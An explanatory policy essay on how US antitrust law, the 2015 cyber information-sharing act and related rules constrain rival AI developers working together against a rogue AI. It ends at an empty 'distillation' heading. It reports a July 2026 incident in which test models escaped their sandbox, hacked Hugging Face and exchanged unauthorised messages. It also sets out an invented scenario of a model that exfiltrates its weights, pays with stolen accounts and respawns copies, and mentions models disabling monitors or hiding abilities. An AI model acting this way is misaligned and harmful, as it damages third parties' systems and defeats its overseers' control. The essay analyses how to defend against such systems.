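# Antitrust and other legal barriers to joint defence by rival AI developers against a rogue system

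## What would joint defence against a rogue AI involve, and which laws does it touch?

A rogue system is an AI system that acts harmfully outside the control of the people responsible for it. In joint defence, two or more competing developers work together to find, contain or shut down such a system. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, sell rival products, and most countries restrict agreements between rivals through antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States. Joint defence also touches computer intrusion statutes, export controls, secrecy rules and ordinary liability law. The closest public example of such an emergency occurred in July 2026, though it involved only one developer.

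### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased research model, when the models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first, through its AI-assisted monitoring. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had run the attack from end to end and that the company had notified law enforcement. At the time, Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible.

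OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two days later an internal alert flagged unusual credential activity on OpenAI's network. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised from that exchange that the two investigations concerned the same incident. It made this public on 21 July.

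In its first statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard of the breach. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages in late May, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders of a security response on 5 July did not understand what those messages meant.

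Once the two companies had made the connection, they investigated the break-in together. OpenAI (2026) reported that it contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem and admitted the company to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and promised to notify the owners of other services where its models had used exposed accounts. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. OpenAI limited their investigation to the week of 7 to 13 July. Their three investigators spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

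The rest of the industry got less information, and got it later. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives had resorted to demanding details in public. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted the technical record opened to the industry and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences. His company had a particular reason to care about access to other developers' models. When its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead worked through more than 17,000 logged events on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download).

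No US state AI law clearly obliged OpenAI to report any of this. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires, in identical terms, frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories of incident require actual injury or very large damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. They thought the incident arguably met parts of this definition but was unlikely to meet all of it. At a hearing on 10 August, a Californian emergency-services official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

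Competition law played no visible part in any of these events. Hugging Face is not a rival frontier developer, and OpenAI could stop the agents by ending its own test runs and locking the model away. OpenAI's ignorance of what its models were doing slowed the response. The problem would be different if a system had established itself on machines its owner did not control.

### An invented case

Suppose a frontier developer, A, discovers that one of its models has copied its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) out of A's network. Copies now run on rented servers in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and China. The model pays with stolen accounts and opens a new copy whenever a provider closes an old one. A cannot stop the model alone, so it asks two rival developers, B and C, and two cloud providers, D and E, for help. D and E own many of the servers,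 and the rest belong to small hosting firms that don't know what they are running.

A's plan could require five kinds of act.

1. Warn and share data. A tells the others what to look for: the stolen accounts, the traces a copy leaves in a server's logs, perhaps transcripts of how the model behaves. The others send back what they find. Exchanges of information between rivals are a classic antitrust concern, and logs contain customers' data, so privacy law comes in as well.

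2. Lend compute, models or staff. C has idle chips, and B has a model that is better than A's at tracing intrusions. Engineers from all three companies move into one team. Putting resources at the service of a joint effort in this way is pooling. It raises questions about the scope of the collaboration and about who gets to see whose trade secrets.

3. Halt work or cut off service. A asks B and C to suspend models that may share the same flaw, and asks D and E to stop serving a list of customers. An agreement between rivals to make, develop or sell less is an output restriction. An agreement not to deal with a particular company is a group boycott. Antitrust lawyers worry more about these two than about anything else in A's plan.

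4. Act on other people's computers. Somebody at A or B logs into a hosting firm's server and deletes a copy without asking. Here the main obstacles are the criminal law on unauthorised access and the bill for anything the deletion breaks.

5. Do any of these things across borders. German, British and Chinese rules then apply alongside American ones, and sending model weights or technical data abroad may need an export licence.

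Some joint defence measures are also forms of routine safety cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists incident sharing, pooled compute and agreed pauses in development among the ways AI companies could cooperate on safety. Companies planning routine safety work have months to negotiate terms and consult regulators, whereas A and its rivals might have only a weekend.

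### How US antitrust law sorts agreements

The central provision is Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890, which declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago limited this to unreasonable restraints, since a literal reading would outlaw most business partnerships. Section 1 also applies only where there is an agreement. It does not cover developer B's own decision to suspend a model after hearing A's warning, but it does apply if B suspends the model because A, B and C have agreed that all three will.

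Courts judge agreements between competitors mainly by two tests. Under the per se rule, a court treats certain agreements as illegal whatever their reasons or effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, gives price-fixing, market division and bid-rigging as examples, and says the parties may offer no defence or justification. Under the rule of reason, a court uses the facts of the case to weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Courts decide most American antitrust cases under the rule of reason, as Felstead notes.

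The choice of legal test often matters more than anything that follows it. In the invented case, a court would very probably judge an exchange of log traces between A and B under the rule of reason, which would let them justify it. A promise by A, B and C to withhold their newest models looks like an output restriction, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, but nobody can be sure in advance that they would do so here. Whether danger to the public can excuse such a promise is a separate and contested question.

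Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case. The Justice Department can bring civil suits, and only it can prosecute. Criminal penalties run up to $100 million for a company, and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. The fine can go higher, to twice the conspirators' gain or the victims' loss. In practice prosecutors charge only intentional and clear violations, so an engineer who joined a good-faith containment effort would be unlikely to face charges. The FTC can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their states' antitrust laws. Private parties can also sue, and the FTC says they bring most antitrust suits.

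A friendly government can offer developers only limited protection from antitrust suits. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement, but the letter doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. Private plaintiffs have the strongest financial reason to sue, because the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024) entitles anyone injured in business or property by an antitrust violation to three times the damage, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee.

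Suppose that A, B and C agree to suspend their paid coding assistants for two weeks while they check them for the flaw that let A's model escape. They have 3 million subscribers between them, each paying $20 a month, so each subscriber loses about $10 worth of service. If a court finds the agreement illegal and accepts that figure, the proven loss is $30 million and the award is triple that, $90 million, before lawyers' fees. Refunds would reduce the loss. Business customers whose own work had stopped might claim much more.

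Plaintiffs have already brought a similar claim. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paid subscribers. The claim may fail, but as of 21 September 2026 company lawyers have reason to expect that somebody will sue over an alleged slowdown.

Acting abroad would give A and its rivals little protection from antitrust law. Section 7 of the Sherman Act excludes much conduct in foreign commerce, but only where it has no direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American trade. Three developers with many American customers could hardly meet that condition. More than 130 foreign competition agencies also have their own rules.

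Companies that want to know beforehand where they stand look for a safe harbour, a rule that conduct meeting set conditions will not count as illegal, or at least that the authorities will leave it alone. The two federal agencies offered a weak version in their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, the guidelines set a general threshold of 20% combined market share. The Biden administration withdrew them in 2024 without replacing them, and Amato and Lill (2026) report that the agencies asked for public comments on new guidance on 23 February 2026. The agencies had also withdrawn a set of health-care policy statements with similar "safety zones" (DLA Piper, 2026). ICLE wants the 20% threshold back, with 25% for joint research and development. Even that might not help in the invented case, because three leading frontier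 developers would probably exceed a quarter of the market by most measures.

### Prohibition, delay and uncertainty

The legal obstacles to A's plan differ in kind and call for different remedies. Some are prohibitions. If the law forbids A to enter a stranger's server, A needs the owner's consent, a court order or a new statute, however good its motives or legal advice.

Other legal barriers cause delay. Some acts, such as certain exports, are lawful once an official approves them, but approval takes time. The July incident gives a rough idea of the time available. By Willison's timeline, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control across several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. At that speed, an approval that takes three weeks would be useless unless the companies had obtained it before the emergency.

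Uncertainty is harder to define as a barrier, because the act may well be legal but nobody can confidently say so when the decision has to be made. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter cooperation even where the fear has little basis, and the withdrawn 2000 guidelines contained a similar admission. If A calls B's lawyer on a Saturday evening and the lawyer agrees to cooperate, B is exposed to an investigation, years of litigation and tripled damages. Refusing carries little legal risk, because most of the harm from A's model falls on other people and a court would make B pay for very little of it. The lawyer's easier choice is therefore to wait until at least Monday, even if a judge would eventually have approved the agreement.

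Specialists still disagree about how much of this doubt existing law can settle. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement among AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons counts as ordinary cooperation or needs special protection. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination as early as 2024. Such requests are a large part of the evidence that legal uncertainty deters companies from cooperating, since a decision not to cooperate leaves no lawsuit or judgment to study. But they come from companies that would benefit from lighter rules.

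## Does protecting the public excuse an agreement between competitors?

American courts have so far refused to excuse agreements between competitors that were claimed to protect the public. In four cases between 1941 and 1990, competitors argued before the Supreme Court that their agreement protected others, and they lost each time. Those competitors stood to profit from their agreements and were not responding to an emergency, so a case about joint defence against a rogue system would involve facts the Court has not considered. But the justices' reasoning was broad enough to apply to most claims that competition endangers the public.

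### Four defences that failed

In the 1930s, American makers of expensive dresses wanted to stop other manufacturers from selling cheap copies. They had no copyrights or patents on their designs, so their trade body, the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, set up its own enforcement. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies and ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It listed uncooperative retailers on red cards, and members refused to sell to them. The Guild's 176 dressmakers sold more than 60% of women's garments in the top price range, so most shops could not do without them. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them under threat.

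In 1941, the Guild told the U.S. Supreme Court that the boycott was reasonable and necessary to protect manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers from the "devastating evils" of copying. The FTC had declined to hear much of its evidence. The Court upheld the FTC because the Guild had set out to destroy a competing way of making and selling dresses.

Justice Hugo Black added that the result would be the same even if copying were a civil wrong in every state. Judge Learned Hand had also ruled against the Guild in the appeal court, but he would have let competitors boycott in self-defence against a crime or a civil wrong. Black's opinion ruled out that defence, which A and its rivals would most naturally raise because A's escaped model pays for its servers with stolen accounts. They would have a better argument if they merely refused to take part in the crime. In a 1929 case about livestock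 dealers, the Court had suggested that traders may do that jointly. This would help D and E if they agreed not to rent servers to accounts they knew to be stolen.

The Supreme Court directly considered a public safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. The Society argued that engineers who won work by bidding low would skimp on design, and that people would get hurt. The trial judge had held the ban unlawful without deciding whether this was true, and the Society wanted the case sent back for a finding on that question.

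The U.S. Supreme Court held that the answer did not matter. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that the ban could improve safety in the way the Society described only by keeping fees up, so the defence confirmed the harm to competition. He called the argument that competition itself threatened the public "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if they are badly made, and exempting them all would amount to repealing the statute.

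In Indiana, dentists agreed to stop sending X-rays to their patients' insurers, who used them to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The dentists said that an X-ray alone was a poor basis for diagnosis and that insurers would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. They also had a financial motive. "The name of the game is money," one of the movement's leaders had told colleagues in 1974.

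In *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court again rejected the engineers' argument that customers with the information they wanted would make unwise or even dangerous choices. The dentists also had no evidence that any patient had come to harm. Justice Byron White's opinion rejected two further excuses that bear on joint defence. The dentists claimed that the insurers' use of X-rays broke Indiana law, but White answered that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because it is unlawful. They also claimed to be carrying out state policy. That would have protected them only if the state had actively supervised what they did, so a state official's encouragement by telephone would not make A's plan immune.

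The last of the four groups, and the one with the most sympathetic cause, was about 100 private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. In 1983 they resolved to take no new cases until the city raised their pay, which the law capped at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. The city gave in, but they too lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) (*Trial Lawyers*). The Court assumed that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the increase had given poor defendants better lawyers, but held that such "social justifications" made the boycott no less unlawful. Three justices disagreed over whether the FTC should have to prove that the lawyers had market power, but none of them accepted the social justifications as a defence.

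### What a court will weigh

Courts use both the per se rule and the rule of reason to judge an agreement's effect on competition. Justice Stevens wrote in 1978 that a court applying either rule does not decide whether competition is good for the public or for the industry. Congress settled that when it passed the Sherman Act. The name "rule of reason" misleads people because a reasonable purpose is not enough to make an agreement lawful.

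A court can still consider safety if it takes the form of a competitive benefit. Competitive benefits include lower prices, larger output, better products and more reliable information for buyers. If B and C jointly develop a tool that detects escaped models, and this makes the service safer for cloud customers, a court can weigh that in their favour. It cannot give weight to a claim that customers are better off without a service they want to buy.

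The justices have occasionally hinted that courts might consider benefits other than competition. In the engineers' case, Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, would have left that question open for professional rules, because he thought the engineers' ban was far too broad to survive under any test. White's opinion in the dentists' case assumed for the sake of argument that concern for patients might sometimes justify a restraint. Neither remark has any force as precedent. The law-review article *Rethinking the Rule of Reason* interpreted the 1978 majority opinion in the engineers' case as ruling out every factor except the effect on competition.

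In *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered limits that the NCAA, which runs American college sport, had placed on the education-related benefits colleges could offer athletes. The NCAA asked for lenient treatment partly because its rules served social aims beyond commerce, and the justices unanimously refused. The law firm Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Reaffirms that Social Benefits Cannot Trump Competition* describes the decision as a reaffirmation of the engineers' case.

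*Alston* may help joint defence on a smaller point. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that companies with a legitimate business purpose need not use the least restrictive means of achieving it. The NCAA lost because its limits were much stricter than its legitimate purpose required. If A and its rivals had a purpose that antitrust law recognises, a court should not condemn what they did that weekend merely because a lawyer could later think of a slightly narrower arrangement.

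### How a safety agreement can be lawful

The oldest route to an excuse is the doctrine of ancillary restraints. In 1711 an English court enforced a bakery seller's promise not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. Without such a promise nobody would pay much for a bakery, so the restriction made a useful sale possible. In 1898 William Howard Taft, then an appeal judge, turned this idea into a general test in a case about makers of iron pipe. Under his test, a restraint may be lawful if it is subordinate to a legitimate transaction and reasonably necessary to it. The pipe makers lost because their agreement's only purpose was to limit competition. They had also argued that their fixed prices were fair, but Taft refused to judge that question because he thought it would lead courts into a "sea of doubt".

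Modern courts apply the test to joint ventures. In a 1985 case, two retailers had built adjoining stores after agreeing that neither would sell the other's main lines of goods. Judge Frank Easterbrook assessed the promise under the rule of reason, which Felstead quotes him as calling the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". Neither retailer would have helped draw customers to the site if its neighbour could then undercut it.

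Suppose A, B and C form one team to trace the escaped copies. B's engineers will see A's logs and perhaps parts of its model. A promise by B not to use what they learn in its own products restricts B, but it is very likely ancillary, because A would be unlikely to open its systems without it. A promise by all three to raise no money from investors until the copies are traced would not be ancillary, because the team can work well without it. A joint suspension of products falls between the two, and its status depends largely on whether the engineers need it to do their work.

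Some agreements between competitors survive antitrust review because they make a product possible. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat a licence covering thousands of composers' songs for a single fee as illegal per se. No composer could have offered such a licence alone, and broadcasters could not practically have negotiated for every song. Sports teams must likewise agree on rules before they have a match to sell. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court therefore applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's television plan, even though the plan limited price and output. It still held the plan unlawful, because the test was whether the restraints enhanced competition and the plan had raised prices. A shared emergency service that finds rogue copies across several clouds could be a new product of this kind, because no single provider can see the other providers' servers.

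A restriction can also be justified if it gives customers better information. In *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a dental association's rules against advertising it considered unverifiable, including claims about quality. The Court accepted that the rules might plausibly help competition by keeping misleading claims out of the market, and told the lower court to examine them more closely before condemning them. By the same reasoning, rival developers might be able to agree not to advertise a model as free of A's flaw until an independent tester has checked it.

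Safety standards offer the most developed route to justifying such an agreement. The 1978 opinion mentions, in a footnote, decisions that upheld marketing restrictions meant to protect the public from a dangerous product, provided the restrictions were reasonably ancillary to that purpose and had no anticompetitive effect. Industries also often write standards together, and buyers benefit when a plug fits every socket. Felstead notes that, by statute, courts judge the work of standards development organisations under the rule of reason, and he suggests that an independent auditor of AI models might qualify as one. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel also thought a standards body could deal with AI safety under existing law.

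In two Supreme Court cases, companies misused a safety standard to hurt a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a small company had begun to sell a new safety device for boilers. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the engineers' boiler code. He helped arrange an official reply implying that devices like the new one were unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. The Court held the Society liable for what its volunteers had done. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a fire-safety body would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the body and vote against the plastic at its annual meeting, where it lost 394 to 390. The Court let the plastic manufacturer's damages stand. It also said that a private standard can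 be acceptable if it is based on expert judgment of the merits and set through procedures that prevent members from using the process to stifle competition.

Developers could meet those conditions if they agreed in advance, through an open body with outside experts, how to recognise a rogue system and when a suspended model may return to service. They could hardly do so in a weekend emergency, when only the leading companies would be in the meeting. There is also a risk of abuse. One Chamber contributor pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", and in 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of using a joint programme on smog controls to delay those controls.

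### Is a rogue system different in kind?

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026), Felstead returns to the question and sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI differs from engineering, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. Stevens assumed that competition improves safety because customers can choose among alternatives. That assumption is weak when the victims are not customers. Someone whose hospital loses its computers to A's model had no chance to choose a safer developer.

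In the engineers' case, too, most of the people who would die if a badly designed bridge collapsed would not be the engineer's clients. The Court knew this, and mentioned harm "to the public at large" in the same passage where it refused an exception. The size of the possible harm from a rogue system is a stronger distinction, but nothing in the opinion suggests that the rule changes above some level of harm.

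A more useful difference is the source of the danger. The engineers blamed price competition itself and wanted less of it. A, B and C would be fighting a particular system that is already doing damage, and most of what they need to do would not reduce competition between them. No court would have to rule that competition is dangerous for them to trace stolen accounts or repair a common flaw. The engineers' case would be an obstacle only where their plan depended on selling less or refusing customers.

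The developers could still try to describe the benefit in competitive terms. If escaped copies are overloading D's servers and emptying customers' accounts, a short suspension might preserve more trade than it prevents, because buyers may abandon a service they cannot trust. A court could consider this without passing judgment on competition itself. The Guild made a similar claim about saving its industry from copyists, but the copyists were competitors selling dresses that people wanted. An escaped model running on stolen accounts is not a competitor in any ordinary sense. Because the argument depends on protecting commerce, it works well for a model that attacks cloud providers but poorly for one that quietly helps somebody make a biological weapon while markets run normally.

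In that case the developers would need a court to weigh lives against lost competition. Another contributor to the Chamber's panel objected that the engineers' case arguably forbids such balancing, and that the antitrust agencies lack the authority and expertise to do it anyway. The contributor also feared that people would soon seek the same treatment for other social and economic aims.

The two-week suspension of coding assistants, which cost subscribers $30 million, illustrates the objection about expertise. Suppose that A's model might otherwise have caused $100 billion of damage. If the suspension removed a one-in-1,000 chance of that, it was worth $100 million, more than three times its cost. If it removed a one-in-10,000 chance, it was worth $10 million, a third of its cost. Nobody could tell a judge with confidence which probability was right, but the companies would know far more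 about it than the judge.

Judges weigh uncertain dangers in other areas of law. When they decide whether a factory took reasonable care, for instance, the law requires them to compare the risk with the burden of avoiding it. Under the Sherman Act, however, the Supreme Court has held since 1978 that a claim that an industry needs less competition should be made to Congress. Congress has granted exemptions before, including for farm cooperatives, insurers and newspapers with joint operating agreements. Without an exemption, A's lawyers could give the rival companies a respectable argument that their emergency is different, but they could not cite a Supreme Court decision that accepts it.

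## Can rivals warn each other and share data about a dangerous system?

The engineers' case does not prevent a simple warning. American antitrust law lets rivals exchange most technical information about a threat, and since 2015 a federal statute has also protected many such exchanges from lawsuits. But that statute deals with attacks on computers, and a dangerous AI system may do harm in other ways. Privacy law, trade secrets and contracts also limit the data a company can send with its warning.

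### When an exchange of information is illegal

Competitors can collude without promising each other anything. If three sellers tell one another what they will charge next month, each can raise its price knowing the others will not undercut it. An agreement to exchange such information can violate Section 1 even if the sellers never agree on prices, and a court may also treat the exchange as evidence of price-fixing. Courts usually judge the exchange itself under the rule of reason, because sharing information can also help a market work.

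By 2014, some companies' lawyers were advising them not to share even data about hackers with competitors. In response, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They were mainly concerned about companies sharing prices, costs, output and business plans, especially current and future figures. For a frontier developer, that would mean the price of its next model, the number of chips it has ordered and its release dates.

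Threat data seldom includes competitively sensitive information such as future prices. The agencies' main example was a threat signature, a string of data that identifies a particular piece of malicious software. A company that receives one can block an attack but learns nothing about what the sender will charge. The agencies would also consider why the companies were sharing data and whether the exchange was likely to harm competition.

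The US antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information relied on a business review letter that the Department of Justice (2000) sent to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange information on security weaknesses and, eventually, on attacks as they happened. The Department did not object, provided the companies did not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. In 1998 it had also approved exchanges about the Year 2000 computer bug, but said it would be concerned if companies used them as cover for an agreement not to deal with certain suppliers. According to the National Law Review, the first business review letter after the 2014 statement concerned TruSTAR, a platform for sharing threat data.

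The ban on discussing future products would be awkward for A and B, because engineers who want to know why A's model escaped may need to ask how A trained it and whether A is training its successor the same way. A can describe the flaw without giving its product schedule, but B may still guess that A will have to withdraw its best-selling model. A could reduce that problem by announcing the withdrawal publicly, so that its customers know as much about it as its rivals do.

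The 2014 statement offers no safe harbour, as Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted, and it does not bind private plaintiffs. It also does nothing about privacy law, according to Braverman's *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014). Much of its reasoning comes from the 2000 guidelines, which have since been withdrawn.

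### The 2015 Act

Congress filled some of these gaps with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the Act's main permissions, lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with any other company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A company may also monitor its own systems for threats, which would let D search its servers for copies of A's model. The Act allows defensive measures too, but a company needs written consent to use them on someone else's system.

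The antitrust exemption applies when two or more private entities exchange indicators, or help each other to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code's definitions extend it to state antitrust law, so far as that law is consistent with federal law. The exemption gives A a defence against state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, which a business review letter does not.

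The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* provides a second protection by requiring courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. This includes suits unrelated to competition, such as a claim for breach of privacy. A company that shares with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system to keep this protection. A hurried call to an FBI agent might not qualify, although the Act leaves companies free to report crimes as before.

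The Act does not permit the conduct that worries antitrust lawyers most, including price-fixing, market division, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. The exclusion of customer lists could cause trouble in A's case, because the stolen accounts belong to real customers of D and E. Sending E the identifiers of the accounts that the model used would be much safer than sending it a file of D's clients with their contact details and spending.

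The Act does not require a company to share an indicator, warn anyone or act on a warning, and a company that stays out of the arrangement incurs no liability under the Act. B's lawyer is therefore more comfortable agreeing to help on a Saturday evening, but refusing is no riskier than before.

The legal basis for these protections is unreliable. They expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored them on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A spending act then extended them to 30 September 2026, as Inside Privacy reported. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported another extension, to 11 December, so the Act is still in force as of 5 December 2026. Information shared before the Act expires stays protected afterwards.

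A dispute largely unrelated to threat data is blocking a longer renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long extension only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups had asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections to 2035.

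The practical effect of the lapses is unclear. According to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, the 2025 expiry "quietly reshaped" how organisations should approach sharing. But Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations that had not yet begun to share. Such discouragement would matter more for AI developers than for security firms with ten years of practice.

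### Does a rogue system fit the definitions?

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describe a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition does not require a human attacker. An indicator can also describe "malicious cyber command and control", which means any method for unauthorised remote access to a system or use of it, whether or not anyone intends harm. A model that runs on D's servers through stolen accounts easily fits. A can therefore tell B, C, D and E which accounts the model used, how it got in and what traces it leaves.

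The Act can also cover a warning given before any attack, because an indicator may describe a security vulnerability, defined as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help to defeat a security control. If the unauthorised messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 revealed a hole in the test environment, the company could probably have described the hole to its rivals under the Act, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A model's tendency to disable its monitors arguably fits the definition too, as an attribute of software that helps to defeat a control, but a judge might not accept that reading.

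Some dangerous behaviour falls outside the Act because it harms no information system. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen is one example, and a model that conceals its abilities during a test is usually another. A could still warn B about either, because an ordinary antitrust analysis would probably favour a technical warning, but A would have no statutory exemption and no right to have a lawsuit promptly dismissed.

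Specialists differ on how serious this gap is. Daniel thought there was a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, though he wanted Congress to update them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the Act does not cover current AI risks. Its writers support the 2026 bill that would protect wider cooperation, and they advised the bill's sponsors. The Act's wording fits Daniel's reading better where a model breaks into computers, but the article is right about biological weapons and most forms of deception.

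Logs need more care than a short warning, because an indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat. A few hundred lines showing how a copy of the rogue system logs in would qualify as an indicator, but a month of complete server logs probably would not. Before sharing, the company must also remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, either by manual review or with software built for the purpose. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer would need about 140 hours to check the 17,000 events that Hugging Face logged in July, so software is the only realistic choice in an emergency.

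Model weights fit these legal protections least well. To recognise an exact copy of A's model, D needs only a hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file, and the 2014 statement lists file hashes among ordinary threat indicators. Even a slight change to the model produces a different hash. D would then need to know how the model behaves, which A could describe without sending the weights. B might want the weights themselves to study how the model evades detection. Handing them over could count as assistance with an investigation, which the antitrust exemption covers. But the protection from other lawsuits covers only indicators and defensive measures, so A would have much less legal cover for sending a rival its most valuable asset than for sending a list of stolen accounts.

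### What AI companies have shared so far

The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement that lets them share information voluntarily, though Felstead notes that it has published very few details of how the arrangement works. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that all six companies were parties to the agreement (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). It covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Where those risks do not involve computer attacks, the 2015 Act does not apply, so the members must rely on ordinary antitrust law.

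The Forum's limited membership also makes the channel less useful in an emergency. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any start-up. Hugging Face, the company attacked in July 2026, was not a member either. In the invented case, the Forum might reach several large cloud providers quickly, since three are members, but it would not reach the small hosting firms.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond exchanging warnings. Each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings. Felstead considers the restriction to public models a shortcoming because the tests could not reveal a problem before release. The restriction also kept the legal risk low, since neither company had to show the other an unreleased product or a launch date. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would give each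 company an early look at its rival's next product.

On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The newspaper also reported that American regulators were signalling scepticism about an exemption for such work. Lehane's remark is evidence against the claim that companies cannot talk at all without new legislation, but it does not show what they felt free to discuss. By 21 September the three companies and SpaceXAI were facing the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged slowdown.

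### The case of distillation

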